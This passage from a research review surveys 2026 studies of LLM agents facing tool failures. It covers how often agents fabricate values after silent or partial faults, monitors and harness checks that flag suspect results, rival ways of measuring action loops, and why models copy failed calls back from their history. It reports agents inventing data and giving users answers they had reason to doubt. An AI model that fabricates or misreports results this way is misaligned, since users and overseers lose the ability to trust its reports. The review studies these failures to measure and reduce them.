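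The paper found that, when faults were lasting, agents that retried more made things up less often. Those that had retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that had retried at most once. Agents usually accepted partial or malformed data the first time they saw it. Telling them never to invent a value reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, presumably because they didn't realise that anything was missing.

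### Monitors that flag a suspect result

Software can also check for bad values on the agent's behalf. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) built a checker that learns rules from fault-free runs of other tasks, such as that a price is always positive or that an order's status always comes from a short list. When a result breaks a rule, the checker leaves the result unchanged and adds a note, which the agent can ignore, identifying the broken rule and listing tools the agent could use to recover.

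On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the notes raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. All the runs already used a prompt that warned about failures. Without the notes, two DeepSeek models completed 27 of 160 runs, whether or not they were given room to reason.

In tau-bench's retail tasks, the same two models gained 14 and 12 points. The smaller model's whole gain came from runs with impossible order statuses, where it completed 20 of 50 instead of 6. When the fault was a payment total that didn't add up, it completed 35 of 50 runs with or without the notes, so there were fewer failures to fix.

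The list of tools was the useful part of the note. Without it, agents did no better than with no note at all, and restoring it added 11.4 points. A precise diagnosis did no measurably better than a general warning, although the test could have missed a difference of less than about 18 points. This suggests that agents lacked more than awareness of the problem, since otherwise the diagnosis alone should have helped.

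A monitor also detects only the faults its rules can express. On faults modelled on real production incidents, Panthi and Abdelfattah's checker detected about 46% overall, with 83% detected in structured values but only 22% in ordinary text. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* has a different limitation. It is a second, stronger model that intervenes only after an error has appeared, so with partial data it did not intervene in 224 of 324 runs, and fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

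### Is the missing error message the whole explanation?

Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error signal and not to the content of what a tool returns. The near-identical rates for the three explicit faults fit this conclusion, as do the zeros that Sethi and colleagues found for timeouts and server errors. But in these comparisons the error message also replaces the bad value, so an agent that reports the error honestly may be responding to the message or may have no number to pass on.

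*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* kept the task, the tool and the point of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. The fabrication rate was 35.2% with misleading partial data and 16.0% with a refusal. This comparison is more careful but has the same difficulty, because the refusal both signalled the fault and removed the data a model could use to fabricate an answer. Either could explain the lower rate.

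To separate the two, a tester has to leave the wrong value in place and add a warning. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) does this with a fault also found in real services. An agent asks a catalogue how many records meet conditions A and B, but the service ignores B and returns the count for A alone, with a normal success code. Nothing in the reply is odd, so the agent can't notice the fault just by reading it. Of 15 public research services, 11 had at least one silent fault of this general type, and one inflated a count 691-fold.

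The harness can detect it with extra queries. In a correct service, the number of records with A and B plus the number with A but not B must equal the number with A. Seven open-weight models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of faulted runs without help. When the harness told them that the result had failed this check, they still gave wrong counts in 70.1%. The warning did register. The models' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. (Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor left 72.2% wrong on the same tasks, because a plausible count seldom breaks a learned rule.)

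A missing signal therefore explains only part of the problem, since many models report a number they have reason to doubt. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in reasoning traces. Agents questioned a search result, sometimes stated the right answer, and then gave the user the wrong one, rarely with a warning. Across the 14 models tested, false search results replaced answers that the model had got right without searching in 56.4% of cases. Some deference to search results is sensible, because people search for facts that may have changed since a model's training. It is harder to defend in the 12.6% of cases in which agents adopted an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

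Checking a result doesn't always reveal that it is wrong. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) corrupted the results of data-analysis tools but left the source tables intact, and the success rate of a GPT-based agent fell by 26 to 39 points, depending on the framework. Some agents checked again and still accepted the wrong answer, especially when the check could also return corrupted data. When the fault occurred only once, rerunning the task was a strong remedy, even without an instruction to verify anything.

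In Dip and colleagues' experiment, when the prompt allowed the model to reply that the count could not be determined, 18.2% of answers were still wrong after a warning, ranging from 0% to 59% across models. Similar permission without a warning had almost no effect. When the harness withheld the failed count and accepted only counts that had passed the check, 1.7% of answers were wrong. This restriction reduced wrong answers without helping the agents recover. The share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents mostly gave no number.

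The effect of a warning alone varied among newer models. It reduced wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with it. The warning also lowered Sol's accuracy on fault-free tasks from 98.6% to 77.8%.

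## Repeating an action that does not work: definitions and rates

An agent that resends a rejected call may be retrying sensibly or may be stuck, and a single repeat doesn't show which. To measure how often agents get stuck, researchers need a rule for when repetition counts as a loop. They use several rules, which so often give different results that a loop rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

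### Three ways to count

The loosest rule uses only the tool's name. Kraishan counted an agent as repeating itself when it called the same tool three or more times in a row, whatever the arguments. This is easy to compute from a trace, but it also counts an agent that reads three different files in a row.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a step in which the agent repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. The earlier call can be any number of steps back, and differences in formatting don't matter. A run with at least one looping action is a looping run, and the loop rate is the share of runs that loop.

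*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from their traces, follows the state of the environment instead. If an agent leaves a state and returns to it, without visiting any other state twice on the way, that stretch of its path is a cycle. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A single cycle is no fault, since an agent may look down a dead end and come back to try another path. It becomes a loop when the agent immediately goes through the same cycle again, with the same states and the same actions. A cycle that runs from step *i* to step *j* contains *j* − *i* actions, so

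loop ratio = (sum of *j* − *i* over all repeated cycles) / (total number of actions)

The sum excludes the first pass through a cycle because the agent may have needed it to learn that the action does not work.

### Ten steps and a wall

One of the environments in *TIDE* is FrozenLake, a grid that the agent must cross to reach a target without falling into a hole. Suppose the agent has a single tool, `move`, which takes a direction and returns the new position. The agent moves down twice, tries five times to move right into a wall, then moves down once and right twice to reach the target. Five of its ten moves did not change its position.

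The same-tool rule classifies this run as repetition because the agent called `move` ten times in a row, but it would classify a perfect walk to the target the same way. The rule in *DeLoop* counts the first push against the wall as new and the next four as looping actions. It classifies the run as looping, and would have done so after the second push. The loop ratio also excludes the first push. It counts four repeated cycles of one action each, so the ratio is 4/10, or 40%.

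Now suppose the agent paces back and forth between two tiles for all ten moves. It completes five cycles of two moves, and four of them are repeats, so the ratio should be 8/10. The equations in *TIDE* instead give an impossible 14/10, because they also count the overlapping cycles that begin on the other tile. Its pseudocode gives zero, because it compares each cycle with the last one it found, which is always an overlapping cycle that began on the other tile. If the released code works like the pseudocode, the published ratios count only repeated actions that changed nothing and leave out pacing.

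Everyday tool use produces other disagreements:

| What the agent does | Same tool three times in a row | Same call, same result | Cycle repeated at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a ticket, gets a 503 error twice, then succeeds | yes | 1 looping action | 1/3 |
| Searches for a product in three wordings and gets the same page each time | yes | none | 0 |
| Checks a server's load three times and sees it fall | yes | none | 0 |
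| Reopens an unchanged file after a lot of other work | no | 1 looping action | 0 |

The first row is a justified retry, but all three rules count it against the agent because none of them accounts for whether the service might recover. The second row is closer to a real loop, since the agent learns nothing from the second and third searches, but the two stricter rules don't count it. An agent can stay stuck indefinitely with a loop ratio of zero if it changes one word each time.

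The file in the last row is a harder case. If the harness has condensed the history and dropped the file's contents, the agent has to reopen the file to read them. This adds nothing new to the trace, which already includes the contents, but it gives the model information that was no longer in its context.

Some rules set a higher threshold to allow a few retries. Chen and colleagues mention that OpenHands, a coding agent, counts itself as stuck only when the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) start counting at the third execution of the same action in the same observed state. Neither rule would flag the two 503 errors or the agent that reopened a file once.

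### Loop ratios in five environments

*TIDE* covers 17 models and five environments. Three are puzzles in which the agent can see everything it needs: FrozenLake, Sudoku, and BlocksWorld, where it rearranges stacks of blocks. In the other two, the agent has to look for information. In AlfWorld it does household tasks described in text, and in WebShop it has to find and buy a product that fits a request. The table gives loop ratios, in percent, for ten of the models.

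| Model | FrozenLake | Sudoku | BlocksWorld | WebShop | AlfWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.3 | 15.7 | 51.0 | 17.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.0 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 36.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 9.8 | 34.3 | 28.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Phi-4 | 24.3 | 21.0 | 12.3 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 1.4 |
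| gpt-oss-120b | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly two thirds of Mistral-7B's moves in FrozenLake were repeats of a cycle it had just completed, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly looped in any environment. In *TIDE*'s figures, the ratio exceeds 10% in 18 of the 85 combinations of model and environment, and Mistral-7B accounts for five of the 18. These figures don't quite support the paper's claim that a majority of the agents have remarkably high ratios.

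Larger models usually loop less. Among five pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same developer, the larger one had the lower ratio in 22 of 25 comparisons. Two of the three exceptions are in FrozenLake, where the ratio rose from 32.0% to 37.7% between the two Qwen3 models and from 5.4% to 9.5% between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B. (The third is a trivial difference in AlfWorld.)

Reasoning has no such consistent effect. With thinking turned on, Qwen3-4B looped much less in FrozenLake and WebShop but more in the other three environments. Phi-4-reasoning nearly stopped looping in FrozenLake and Sudoku, but its ratio in WebShop was 35.7%, compared with 2.6% for Phi-4. The gpt-oss-120b model, which also reasons, had ratios of 1% or less in the puzzles and over 9% in both environments that require a search. A model that can work out a Sudoku in advance may still fail to find a useful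 next action when a shopping website doesn't respond as expected.

Agents that work from screenshots looped more than expected for the size of their models. *TIDE* also analyses existing traces from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, tests in which agents operate a phone or a desktop computer. Qwen3-VL-235B, a very large model that can read images, had a loop ratio of 32.6% on the phone tasks. GPT-4o, paired with a smaller model that located the items to click, reached 36.8% in OSWorld. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 1.4% in OSWorld but 21.6% in WindowsAgentArena, where its performance score was zero. For most of these agents, about half of the looping actions in OSWorld were clicks, often on a target the agent kept missing.

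*TIDE* calculates these percentages by dividing the looping actions in all runs by the total number of actions, so long runs count for more, and the result is not the share of tasks in which an agent loops. Suppose an agent solves nine tasks in five moves each. On the tenth, it makes three useful moves and then pushes against a wall 27 times until it reaches the limit. Its loop ratio is 26/75, or 35%, although it looped in one task out of ten. By the measure in *DeLoop*, its loop rate would be 10%. Failed runs tend to be the longest, which by itself makes a high loop ratio go with a low success rate.

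### Why few loops do not guarantee success

*TIDE* calls a low loop ratio a necessary but not sufficient condition for improving well over a run. It is clearly right that a low ratio is not sufficient. In FrozenLake, Llama-3.1-8B had a loop ratio of 5.4%, far below Qwen3-4B's 32.0%, but it solved only 12% of the tasks, while Qwen3-4B solved 59%. In WebShop, DeepSeek-V3.2 never looped but still failed 59% of the time.

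An agent can fail in many ways without repeating itself and still get a perfect loop ratio. In FrozenLake, it can step into a hole. In WebShop, it can buy the wrong product on its first attempt, or browse a different page at every step until it runs out of actions. All the prompts in *TIDE* also offer a `stop` action, so an agent can give up before it starts looping.

A model can loop often and still solve most tasks, so the claim that success requires few loops is too strong, at least for a model's overall results. Qwen3-30B solved 61% of the FrozenLake tasks with a loop ratio of 37.7%. When Qwen3-4B switched to thinking, its loop ratio in BlocksWorld rose from 15.8% to 28.5%, but its success rate also rose, from 40% to 77%. It presumably looped heavily in the tasks it still couldn't solve.

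Yu and colleagues come closer to testing cause and effect, because they stopped an agent from looping and changed nothing else. Their agent runs on Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. In MapReader, a text game about navigating and fetching an object, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it never executed an action a third time in the same state, but only 3 of the 64 in which it did. This contrast suggests that loops caused all the failures.

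Repeated actions explained only some of Jev's failures. When the software replaced each such repeat with Jev's next-best choice, excess repetitions fell from 5,462 to 42, but the success rate rose only from 39% to 62%. Another version let a larger language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, choose up to two actions whenever Jev was about to repeat itself. This version solved 97% of the tasks, even though it left 282 excess repetitions. In most of the tasks that Jev still failed when repeats were blocked, success required a better choice of next action.

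### Once an agent is already repeating itself

A loop ratio reflects both how easily an agent falls into a loop and how long it stays there. The snapshots in *MIRAGE-Bench* isolate the second. To make them, the researchers ran agents on website tasks, searched the traces for repeated actions, and checked by hand that the agent, not a broken website, was at fault. They then froze the history at the third repetition, reasoning that people rarely try the same thing more often than that, and again at the sixth as an extreme case.

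In one snapshot, an agent is looking for an order placed in April 2023. It has clicked the same link three times, although the page contains no such link. Each time it has given itself a new reason, first that the order must be on page 2 of the history, then on page 1, then on page 2 again. A judge model sorts the tested model's next action into one of three types:

- The model clicks the same link again and shows no sign of having noticed the repetition.
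- It does something else but doesn't mention the repetition, so the change may be luck.
- It notes that the click has failed several times and tries something else.

The paper reports the rate of the first type and an average score that counts the second type as half a point and the third as a full point. The last two columns below are calculated from those two figures.

| Model | Repeats the action | Changes without comment | Notices and changes |
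|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% | 6% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |

All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the rates describe an earlier generation. Size made little difference. Qwen2.5-72B repeated the action only about four points less often than a model a tenth of its size. The newer Claude did worse than the older one. Small gaps between models are weak evidence, since the judge matched human labels in only about 76% of a sample of 160 responses. Still, nothing in the table resembles the steep decline with size in *TIDE*. Larger models may mainly be better at not entering loops, and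 have less of an advantage once the history is full of failed attempts. This is only a guess, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and models.

The table can't show how long a loop would last. GPT-4o repeated the action in about a third of the snapshots. If each later decision carried the same independent risk, it would repeat the action three more times in a row in only about 4% of cases. But the decisions are probably not independent, because a situation that leads a model to repeat an action once will tend to do so again. The main results also combine snapshots from the third and sixth repetitions, so they don't show whether a longer history of failure makes a model more or less likely to repeat the action.

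### Loops at the frontier

Exact loops that use up a whole run have become rare in the strongest models. Isolated repeats still occur, and they are more common when the harness shortens the history.

The newest models finish tasks quickly, which is part of the evidence for the decline. Yu and colleagues also let seven language models from 2026 choose every action themselves, with a limit of 100 actions per task. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.5 solved all 334 tasks, which came from ALFWorld, MapReader and a cooking game. GPT-6 Astra needed an average of 9.5 actions in ALFWorld and 12.7 in MapReader. Runs that short can't contain a long loop, although they could contain a repeat or two. Six of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's eight failures in the cooking game came from an action it couldn't undo, such as ruining an ingredient, and none came from running out of actions.

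Jev is just as recent but still gets stuck in loops, as older models did. It ran out of actions in 30 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, 61 of the 100 MapReader tasks and 43 of the 100 cooking games, and each time it ran out, it had entered a loop. Developers now use such models because they are cheap and fast, so loops may well persist even in products whose makers could afford a model that doesn't loop.

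Chen and colleagues found that strong models also repeat calls whose results they have already seen. They tested Qwen3 and Gemini models on CodeGym, a set of tasks that each require many tool calls. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, it made at least one exact repeat in 29.0% of runs. When the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), the rate was 57.3%, mainly because the summary can drop the record of what the agent has done. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the rate was 64.7%. The much larger Qwen3-32B still made exact repeats in 38.5% of runs with summaries.

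Chen and colleagues tested three Gemini models with both full histories and summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped least with the full history, but its rate rose most with summaries, to 2.9 times the original. That increase probably overstates the effect of summarising, because the comparison sets all full-history runs against only those summarised runs that grew long enough to trigger a summary, and longer runs have more chances to contain a repeat. The limit is also far below what Gemini 3.1 Pro can normally read, so its rate with summaries is a poor guide to how often it loops in ordinary use.

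With summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of the runs that contained a repeat and 12% of those that didn't. Qwen3-8B failed in 85% and 68%, respectively. Some of the gap must come from harder tasks, which produce both more repeats and more failures. This kind of loop can also be mild. Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed about half of the runs in which it repeated itself, and a single repeat is enough for a run to count, even if the model only rereads one result and moves on with little lost.

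*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with *TIDE*, tested agents in environments whose rules they had to discover. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off. Otherwise, the agent gets a general failure message and nothing changes. The rules stay fixed during a run, so repeating a failed press in the same state always wastes a step, unlike repeating a call to an overloaded service, which may succeed.

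The researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro, the best model in their tests, and marked every problem they saw, so a run could have more than one.

| Problem | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| Explored too little | 38 |
| Failed to use something it had already found out | 27 |
| Repeated invalid actions despite clear feedback | 13 |
| Could not form a plan | 2 |

Repetition appeared in 28% of the failures, too many to consider the problem solved in early 2026. In the same paper, models with higher loop ratios succeeded less often. But limited exploration was almost three times as common as repetition. Xu and colleagues give the example of a light that responds only when light 2 is on and light 1 is off. An agent switches on light 2, finds that the new light works, and concludes that it only needed light 2. Later the new light fails to respond because light 1 is on, but the agent has no reason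 to check light 1 because it believes only light 2 matters.

That agent may try a new switch at every step and never repeat an action exactly, but it is still stuck because it keeps acting on the same mistaken idea. Gemini 3 Pro turned on all the lights in 44% of attempts when it had to work out the rules and in every attempt when the prompt included them, so it had trouble discovering the rules rather than applying them.

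Rules that compare calls or states can't identify this kind of failure. Kraishan's looser count includes some cases because it ignores the arguments, but it can't distinguish a fruitless series of variations from a careful search. To tell them apart, someone has to judge whether each attempt tested something new. Counting exact loops also misses the sign-in requests that Xu and Wu recorded in GPT-6 Astra, since an agent that hands work back after one failed call repeats nothing.

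## Why models repeat failed actions, and what stops them

In August 2026, Esmail Gumaan found that small models repeat failed calls because the harness adds each failed call to the history, and the models tend to copy text that is already there. The finding comes from the snapshot experiments in *Feedback That Backfires*, which tested the common explanation that the model did not understand the error message. If that explanation were right, a clearer message or a better model would solve the problem.

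### What an error message does to the next call

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a call gives the probability that the model will write exactly that call. Gumaan calculated this for the same failed call twice, first with the history as it stood before the attempt and then with the call and its error message added. The corrective gain compares the two:

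corrective gain = log P(failed call, before) − log P(failed call, after)

The gain is positive if the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call, as a harness designer would hope, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely. The logarithms are natural, so the gain is in nats, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7.

The record adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan also scored the call with a third history, in which the tool replies only "Call recorded." The rise in log-probability then splits into two parts:

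copying part = log P(after a neutral reply) − log P(before)

meaning part = log P(after the error) − log P(after a neutral reply)

The copying and meaning parts add up to the corrective gain with its sign reversed. Suppose that before the attempt, the support-ticket agent has a 1% chance of calling `create_ticket` without the required `priority` field. The chance rises to 15% when the history contains that call and a neutral reply, and to 20% when it contains the call and the real error message. The corrective gain is ln 0.01 − ln 0.20, or −3.0 nats. Copying accounts for 2.7 nats of the rise in log probability, and meaning for 0.3. If the error message worked as intended, the meaning part would be strongly negative and would bring the chance back down.

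In Gumaan's simulated office tasks, the gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats. Copying accounted for 14.5 nats of that, or 83%. Each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely.

Multiplied over a whole call, these ratios become enormous and hard to interpret, because the starting probability is tiny. Gumaan therefore also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. A stricter test assumed that the model always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding). Under this test, the model would never have written the failed call token for token before the failure, but would have done so in 19% of cases afterwards.

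| Model | Parameters | Share before | Share after | Exact repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |

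The failed call became more likely relative to the correct call in every model, but nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. Copying also raised the correct call's log-probability, since the correct call usually differs from the failed one in a single argument. That increase was only 4.3 nats, though, and the failed call's was about 13 nats larger.

The meaning part was slightly positive on these tasks, perhaps because an error message repeats the names of the tool and the argument. In a second set of tasks, three of the models had to repair Python programs and read the interpreter's error messages. The meaning part was slightly negative there, so the models learned something from the errors, but the copying part was far larger.

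Gumaan found that cutting the error message to a bare category, or adding a hint that named the right argument, did not measurably change how likely the model was to repeat a failed call. Quoting the failed call in the message, as some software does, raised the log-probability of a repeat by 0.7 nats. Relative to a single failure, the log-probability of another repeat was 3.3 nats higher after two identical failures and 4.0 nats higher after three.

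### Forbidding, deleting or rewording the failed call

Telling the model not to repeat failed calls changed the log-probability of a repeat by 0.07 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The failed call stays in the history, where the model can still copy it. Gumaan also cites earlier findings that naming something in a prompt makes a model more likely to produce it, even when the prompt forbids it.

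Replacing the call with a description worked much better. The harness wrote, for example, that the first attempt to use `create_event` had failed because of a badly formatted argument, which kept the diagnosis but dropped the text of the call. This removed 76% of the effect and cut exact repeats to zero in five models and to 2% in the sixth. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed reduced the log-probability of a repeat at least as much, so the benefit came from removing the text. The model may still need the diagnosis to write a correct call.

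Gumaan then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks, with up to six steps each and greedy decoding.

| What the harness does with a failed call | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one | Runs ending in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat it | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
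| Keeps the call but stops the model writing it again | 8% | 12% | 42% |
| Deletes the call and the error | 80% | 67% | 33% |

Deleting the failed attempt was by far the worst option for repetition. It restored the exact history that had produced the mistake, and under greedy decoding the same history always produces the same call. An agent that fails at its first step and repeats that call five times has a repeat rate of 83%, so 80% is close to the maximum. With some randomness in the choice of tokens, the agent would at least have a chance of doing something else. (In other experiments, deleting the failed exchange made some models stop.)

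The snapshots gave a different result because Gumaan had made their failed calls by damaging correct ones. The models were unlikely to write such calls themselves, and hardly ever chose them before seeing them. In a full run, the failed call is the model's own first choice, so deleting it removes the text to copy but leaves whatever led to the mistake. Gumaan concludes that the history after a failure must differ from the history before it, and that the difference must not be the failed call itself.

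Fewer repeats did not lead to more solved tasks. Only the instruction not to repeat increased the number of solved tasks, by four, although its effect on repetition was too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The sample of 24 tasks is too small to explain why. In one run, after a block stopped the model from repeating a failed `write_file` call, it sent the same call four more times with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument. Many of the model's other mistakes did not involve repetition. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose where the task needed a tool call.

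### Do larger models do the same?

Gumaan's models have between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most commercial agents have. In SmolLM2, the only family he tested at several sizes, the effect shrank from 23.9 to 18.6 to 13.9 nats as the models grew. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Gumaan warns against relying on this estimate, which ranges from 20 to 79 billion when one model at a time is left out.

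Evidence from Qwen3-8B suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues took 150 points where the model had looped, rebuilt the history at each point in several versions, and sampled the model's next action from each version.

| History the model reads | Chooses the call |
|---|---|
| Before it has ever made the call | 73.7% |
| Immediately after the call and its result | 4.9% |
| At the later point where it looped | 16.5% |
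| At that later point, with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

Here the record made a repeat much less likely, although the effect weakened as more steps followed. In a similar test, replacing the record with a one-line statement of the action and its result made almost no difference. The model repeated the call in 17.6% of samples with the one-line statement and 15.3% with the original text.

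These findings don't refute Gumaan's, because the calls had returned usable results, which give a model more reason to move on than a failure does. Copying also can't add much to the probability of a call that the model already chooses 74% of the time. Still, a developer should not hide failed calls from a larger model based on experiments with models this small.

The same experiments help explain why summarised histories increase looping. With summaries, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that the history still contained word for word, close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. Another 32.1% repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. Asking for summaries that listed past actions explicitly didn't solve this. With one such list, 62.7% of runs looped.

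Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without summaries on the same tasks, and its loop rate rose 1.9-fold with summaries, from 33.1% to 61.9%. This is a fairer comparison than the one behind the apparent 2.9-fold rise.

### When nothing new comes back

An environment can also keep an agent in a loop by returning the same observation after every failed action. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) studied this with a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent has to discover these dependencies and free the target joint within 20 moves.

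OpenAI's o1 chose moves for a robot arm to carry out. After each move, it received a photograph, a photograph with depth information, or an exact list of the joints' positions. It solved eight of ten trials with each kind of input, reaching that success rate after 11 moves with photographs and 15 with the list. Yet it misjudged the result of a move in 21.7% of steps with photographs and only 4.9% with the list. More misjudgments didn't always go with better performance, because o1 misjudged results most often with depth images (26.8%) but did worse with them than with plain photographs. Ten trials for each input are too few to support firm conclusions.

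Zenkri and Brock then tested the effect of errors directly in a text-only simulation with GPT-4o. With a set probability, the software reported the opposite of what the model's move had done. They ran 30 trials at each of seven probabilities. With accurate reports, GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials, and roughly 80% of trials contained action loops. When 40% of the reports were false, it solved roughly two thirds of trials, about 2.85 times as many, and the share with loops was about 26% lower. With even more false reports, loops became more common again and success fell.

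Zenkri and Brock suggest that when a joint doesn't move, the puzzle stays unchanged, so the model reads the same state again and gets no new information that might prompt a different choice. A false report would break this pattern. They call this a candidate mechanism, which is fair, because false reports could also have helped in ways unrelated to loops. Both models are now old, and the paper defines a loop broadly, as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a trial, even with other moves in between.

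Misleading an agent on purpose would be a poor remedy, because accurate information was enough to solve the puzzle. A simple trial-and-error strategy based on how people solve such puzzles succeeded in every trial with the physical lockbox, using the exact positions. o1 made poor use of the accurate information.

Overconfidence may be another cause. The agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* that kept clicking a nonexistent link gave a new reason each time to expect success. Even when it had the exact list of positions, o1 misstated the effect of its own move in four of ten trials. But a model's written reason may only rationalise a choice it would have made anyway, so this is weaker evidence of a cause than Gumaan's experiments, which changed one part of the history at a time.

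### Loops in the harness's own code

Sometimes the program around the model causes the loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a tool that searches source code for cycles that can keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 public projects, checked its 74 reports by hand, and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases), unlimited tool calls (16), and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

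LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and tries to parse the answer. If parsing fails, the program discards the error and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The model can't correct its format because it never receives the error. An NVIDIA virtual assistant has a similar fault. When the model's reply is empty or malformed, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and queries the model again. Each failure lengthens the history and makes the next query more expensive.

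Agent frameworks usually offer limits on rounds or retries, but developers sometimes leave them out or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit on the rounds within one agent doesn't help if an outside program keeps restarting the agent. Hou and colleagues recommend limits on rounds, retries, time and history size, since a program should not depend on the model to stop calling tools.

The confirmed faults affect only 0.7% of the projects, and the search missed at least seven others. It covers only faults visible in the code and doesn't measure how often these programs get stuck in practice. A hard limit fixes such a fault by ending the cycle, but it can't help the agent find a better action.

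### Blocking repeats and reminding the agent

Loop detectors in coding agents such as OpenHands and OpenDev compare recent calls. When too many match, the harness can block the call, warn the model or end the run. Chen and colleagues compared these responses on 300 tasks, using Qwen3-8B with a summarised history. The last two rows of the table show their own training method, DeLoop.

| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
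|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Block exact repeats | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| Remind the model when it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Ask it to criticise its own work when stuck | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| End the run when it is stuck | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
| DeLoop | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |
| DeLoop with examples from other environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 | 9,600 |

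The blocker's 5.7% includes only calls that ran. In 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model had to write every refused call in full, so blocking saved no tokens. This blocker also refuses useful repeats, such as rerunning tests after an edit or retrying a request once a service has recovered. Ending the run saved some tokens but stopped the agent on tasks it would otherwise have solved.

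More randomness didn't reduce loops either, although Gumaan's explanation of greedy decoding suggests it might. Sampling tokens at a temperature of 0.7, instead of always taking the likeliest, raised the loop rate to 63.3%, but it also raised the share of tasks solved to 29.3%.

Written cues are meant to leave the decision with the agent. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, tested them with ToolPulse, software that adds a message to a tool's result when it detects a problem such as three identical calls in a row. They used three recent models on 90 bug-fixing tasks in Python, C++ and Java. Each model attempted each task once without help and once with each of four kinds of cue:

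- a short reminder that describes the repetition
- the reminder with fixed advice on what to do
- the reminder and the tool's result in a structured format
- advice that a second, fast model writes for the situation

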